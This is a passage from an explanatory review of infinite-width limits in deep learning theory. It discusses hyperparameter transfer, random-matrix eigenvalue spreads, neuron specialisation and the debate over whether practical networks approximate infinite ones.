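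Later work has extended the method beyond width. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, combined rules for width and depth with rules for the batch size (the amount of data used in each step) and the total amount of training data. In their scheme, for a common optimiser called AdamW, the learning rate changes by a factor of

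√(growth in batch size / growth in data).

With 16 times as much data and batches four times as large, the learning rate halves. When weight decay was scaled by the same factor, it transferred between batch sizes, although the 2022 work listed it among the settings that do not transfer.

They also tuned settings separately for 13 types of module, using a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens. At that size, a model with one set of tuned settings for all modules needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then copied the separate settings, without further tuning, to a run with about 600 times the computing budget, where training was 1.32 times faster than with a single set. *DistP* (2026) extends transfer to training in which several machines update their own copies of a model and combine them only occasionally.

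The rules for batch size and data come from a different limit, in which training approaches a continuous random process as its steps become very small. Their success is evidence that limits are useful in training, but not that practical networks are close to their infinite-width limits.

### When the data grow with the width

Most theorems about infinite width hold the training set, the input dimension and the number of steps fixed while the width n goes to infinity. But in large-scale training, developers increase the data along with the model. Lauditi and colleagues trained language models with widths from 192 to 1,536 on 4 billion tokens, or about 5 million tokens per neuron of width at width 768. A network that is infinitely wide relative to its data can fit all of it exactly, so this limit cannot explain why larger models reach a lower loss when data are plentiful. Vyas, Atanasov and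 co-workers likewise cautioned that their results are for a fixed training time and do not cover limits in which it grows with the width.

A random layer shows why the ratio matters. Let n neurons read d inputs through a matrix W whose entries have variance 1/n. Infinite-width theory with fixed d replaces the table of inner products WᵀW by its average, whose eigenvalues are all 1. If n and d are both large, the eigenvalues actually spread between

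(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²,

a result that mathematicians call the Marchenko–Pastur law. At width 10,000, the range is 0.81 to 1.21 for 100 inputs, but 0 to 4 for 10,000 inputs. If n and d grow together, the spread never shrinks.

The input dimension also affects how much a training step can achieve. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, first let the width go to infinity and then let the amount of data and the input dimension grow together. One gradient step of size η adds a pattern aligned with the targets to the kernel of each layer. For ridge regression with the kernel of layer l, the strength of the effect depends on

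k = η² l(l + 1)(2l + 1)/(6d).

With η = 1 and l = 3, k is 1.4 for 10-dimensional inputs and 0.0028 for 5,000-dimensional ones. A step that changes the predictions substantially for 10-dimensional inputs barely changes them for 5,000-dimensional ones, unless the step size grows with the input dimension d. Even a large enough step helps only if the inputs vary strongly in a direction that the target depends on. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that the step never beats well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs.

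Lauditi and colleagues studied both kinds of limit by tracking the singular values of the hidden weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches signals in different directions. In a random matrix, these values fill a continuous band. Training changes the matrix along particular directions, and a strong enough change pushes a singular value out of the band. For a square random matrix with entries of variance 1/n, the band runs from 0 to 2. If we add one direction of strength s, chosen independently of the matrix, a value leaves the band only if s is above 1. It then sits at s + 1/s, so a change of strength 2 produces a value at 2.5. Changes made by training depend on the starting weights, and Lauditi and colleagues derived the condition that accounts for this dependence.

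The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 matched the infinite-width limit with fixed data. In ResNets of widths from 256 to 2,048, the band stayed in place, and a few values left it in almost the same way at every width. On ImageNet, however, training changed the shape of the whole band, and it did so more strongly in the language models. The paper's infinite-width theory, in which training adds a limited number of directions to a random matrix, cannot account for this change in shape.

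They suggest that the number of outputs is responsible, because each output contributes its own directions to the weight updates. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but a language model has an output for each vocabulary entry, here about 50,000, which is far more than the width. Its updates can therefore affect every direction in the matrix. In a linear model with the number of outputs proportional to the width, the band did deform, and the largest eigenvalue still converged as the width grew. That would be consistent with learning rates transferring between language models of different sizes. However, the calculation covers only one training step in a network without activation functions, so it is only a candidate explanation for language models.

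### Neurons that specialise

Infinite-width theories also assume that many neurons contribute to each part of a layer's computation, so that averages over the layer are reliable. This can fail if only a few neurons carry out one part. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, studied networks after long training with noise and weight decay, which is equivalent to drawing a network from a probability distribution. They say a neuron specialises when its weighted sum stops varying randomly around zero and settles on a fixed multiple of one feature of the input.

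They estimate the number of specialised neurons by balancing two costs. Suppose the target is a cubic function of one direction in d-dimensional space, the network has kernel scaling, and M of the n neurons in the last hidden layer specialise in that direction. Each of them must line up its weights against the noise and weight decay, at a cost of about d. The specialised neurons make up a share M/n of the layer, and building the target from such a small share costs about n/M. The total,

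M d + n/M,

is smallest when M = √(n/d). With d = 100 and n = 10,000, that is 10 neurons, at a total cost of 2,000. With one specialised neuron or with 100, the total would be 10,100.

The number of training examples the network needs grows in proportion to this quantity. Without specialisation, it is the fixed kernel's d³, or a million for d = 100. By this estimate, the kernel solution makes it smaller only when the width n exceeds about d⁵, or 10 billion. So under kernel scaling, a network of any practical width would learn this target with a few specialised neurons, even though the hidden layer does not learn in the infinite-width limit.

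Experiments with one hidden layer agreed with the prediction that the number of specialised neurons grows as √(n/d), so their share of the layer shrinks as n grows. Widening the layer from 10,000 to a million neurons raises their number from 10 to 100 but lowers their share from 0.1% to 0.01%. The distribution of the layer's neurons therefore reflects the specialised ones less and less, although they carry what the network has learned.

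Averages over such small groups are also noisy. If neurons specialised independently, a group with an expected size of 10 would vary by about 3 between seeds, or 30%, while an average over the whole layer of 10,000 neurons would vary by about 1%. When n is close to d, the formula gives about one neuron, so there is no averaging. In a ReLU network that learned a parity, Rubin and colleagues found that the number of specialised neurons stayed finite instead of growing with the width.

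Their method is a heuristic for networks trained to equilibrium, and they tested it on small networks and single attention layers. The number of neurons that take part also depends on the scaling. In the four-type network with mean-field scaling, a quarter of the neurons took part at every width.

### The optimistic case and the objections to it

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about limits of this kind. They describe a belief that many theorists share, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to networks of infinite size. They compare this to solving an equation for a continuous fluid on a grid, where a finer grid takes more computation and gives a smaller error. If the hypothesis is right, finite size saves computation and memory but typically makes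 a network perform worse.

Some evidence fits this well. Besides the agreement across widths, Yang, Hu and colleagues trained four-layer GPT-3-style models of widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same settings. Wider models had an equal or lower loss almost throughout training.

Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis is neither precise nor proven, and that finding a general benefit of finite size that cannot be had in any other way would refute it. The known cases in which narrower networks do better do not establish such a benefit. Under kernel scaling, a moderate width often beats a very large one, but mean-field scaling gives very wide networks the same benefit by preserving feature learning. The narrow ensembles that outperformed wide networks on mislabelled images are a stronger candidate, but the 2023 experiments did not settle whether stopping the wide networks earlier or regularising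 them more would have closed the gap.

Chizat and colleagues objected in 2019 that networks that perform well are far from the kernel limit. That objection has held up, but it doesn't apply to the mean-field limit. The findings on language models are a more serious problem for the optimists. They come partly from the same people, as Blake Bordelon is an author of the 2023 study of width, the 2026 study of singular values and the optimistic paper.

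Simon and colleagues accept that practical widths are far smaller than the data sets, and that the theory behind transferring hyperparameters does not fully explain why it works. They respond with joint limits, in which the data and the network grow together. This is reasonable because the hypothesis requires only that some infinite model exists, not that its data stay fixed. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when one limit fails, researchers can always look for another. The hypothesis would be much better supported if someone worked out a joint limit for deep nonlinear networks with many outputs and used it to predict the loss of language models at several widths. The joint limits that Lauditi and colleagues solved cover only linear networks.
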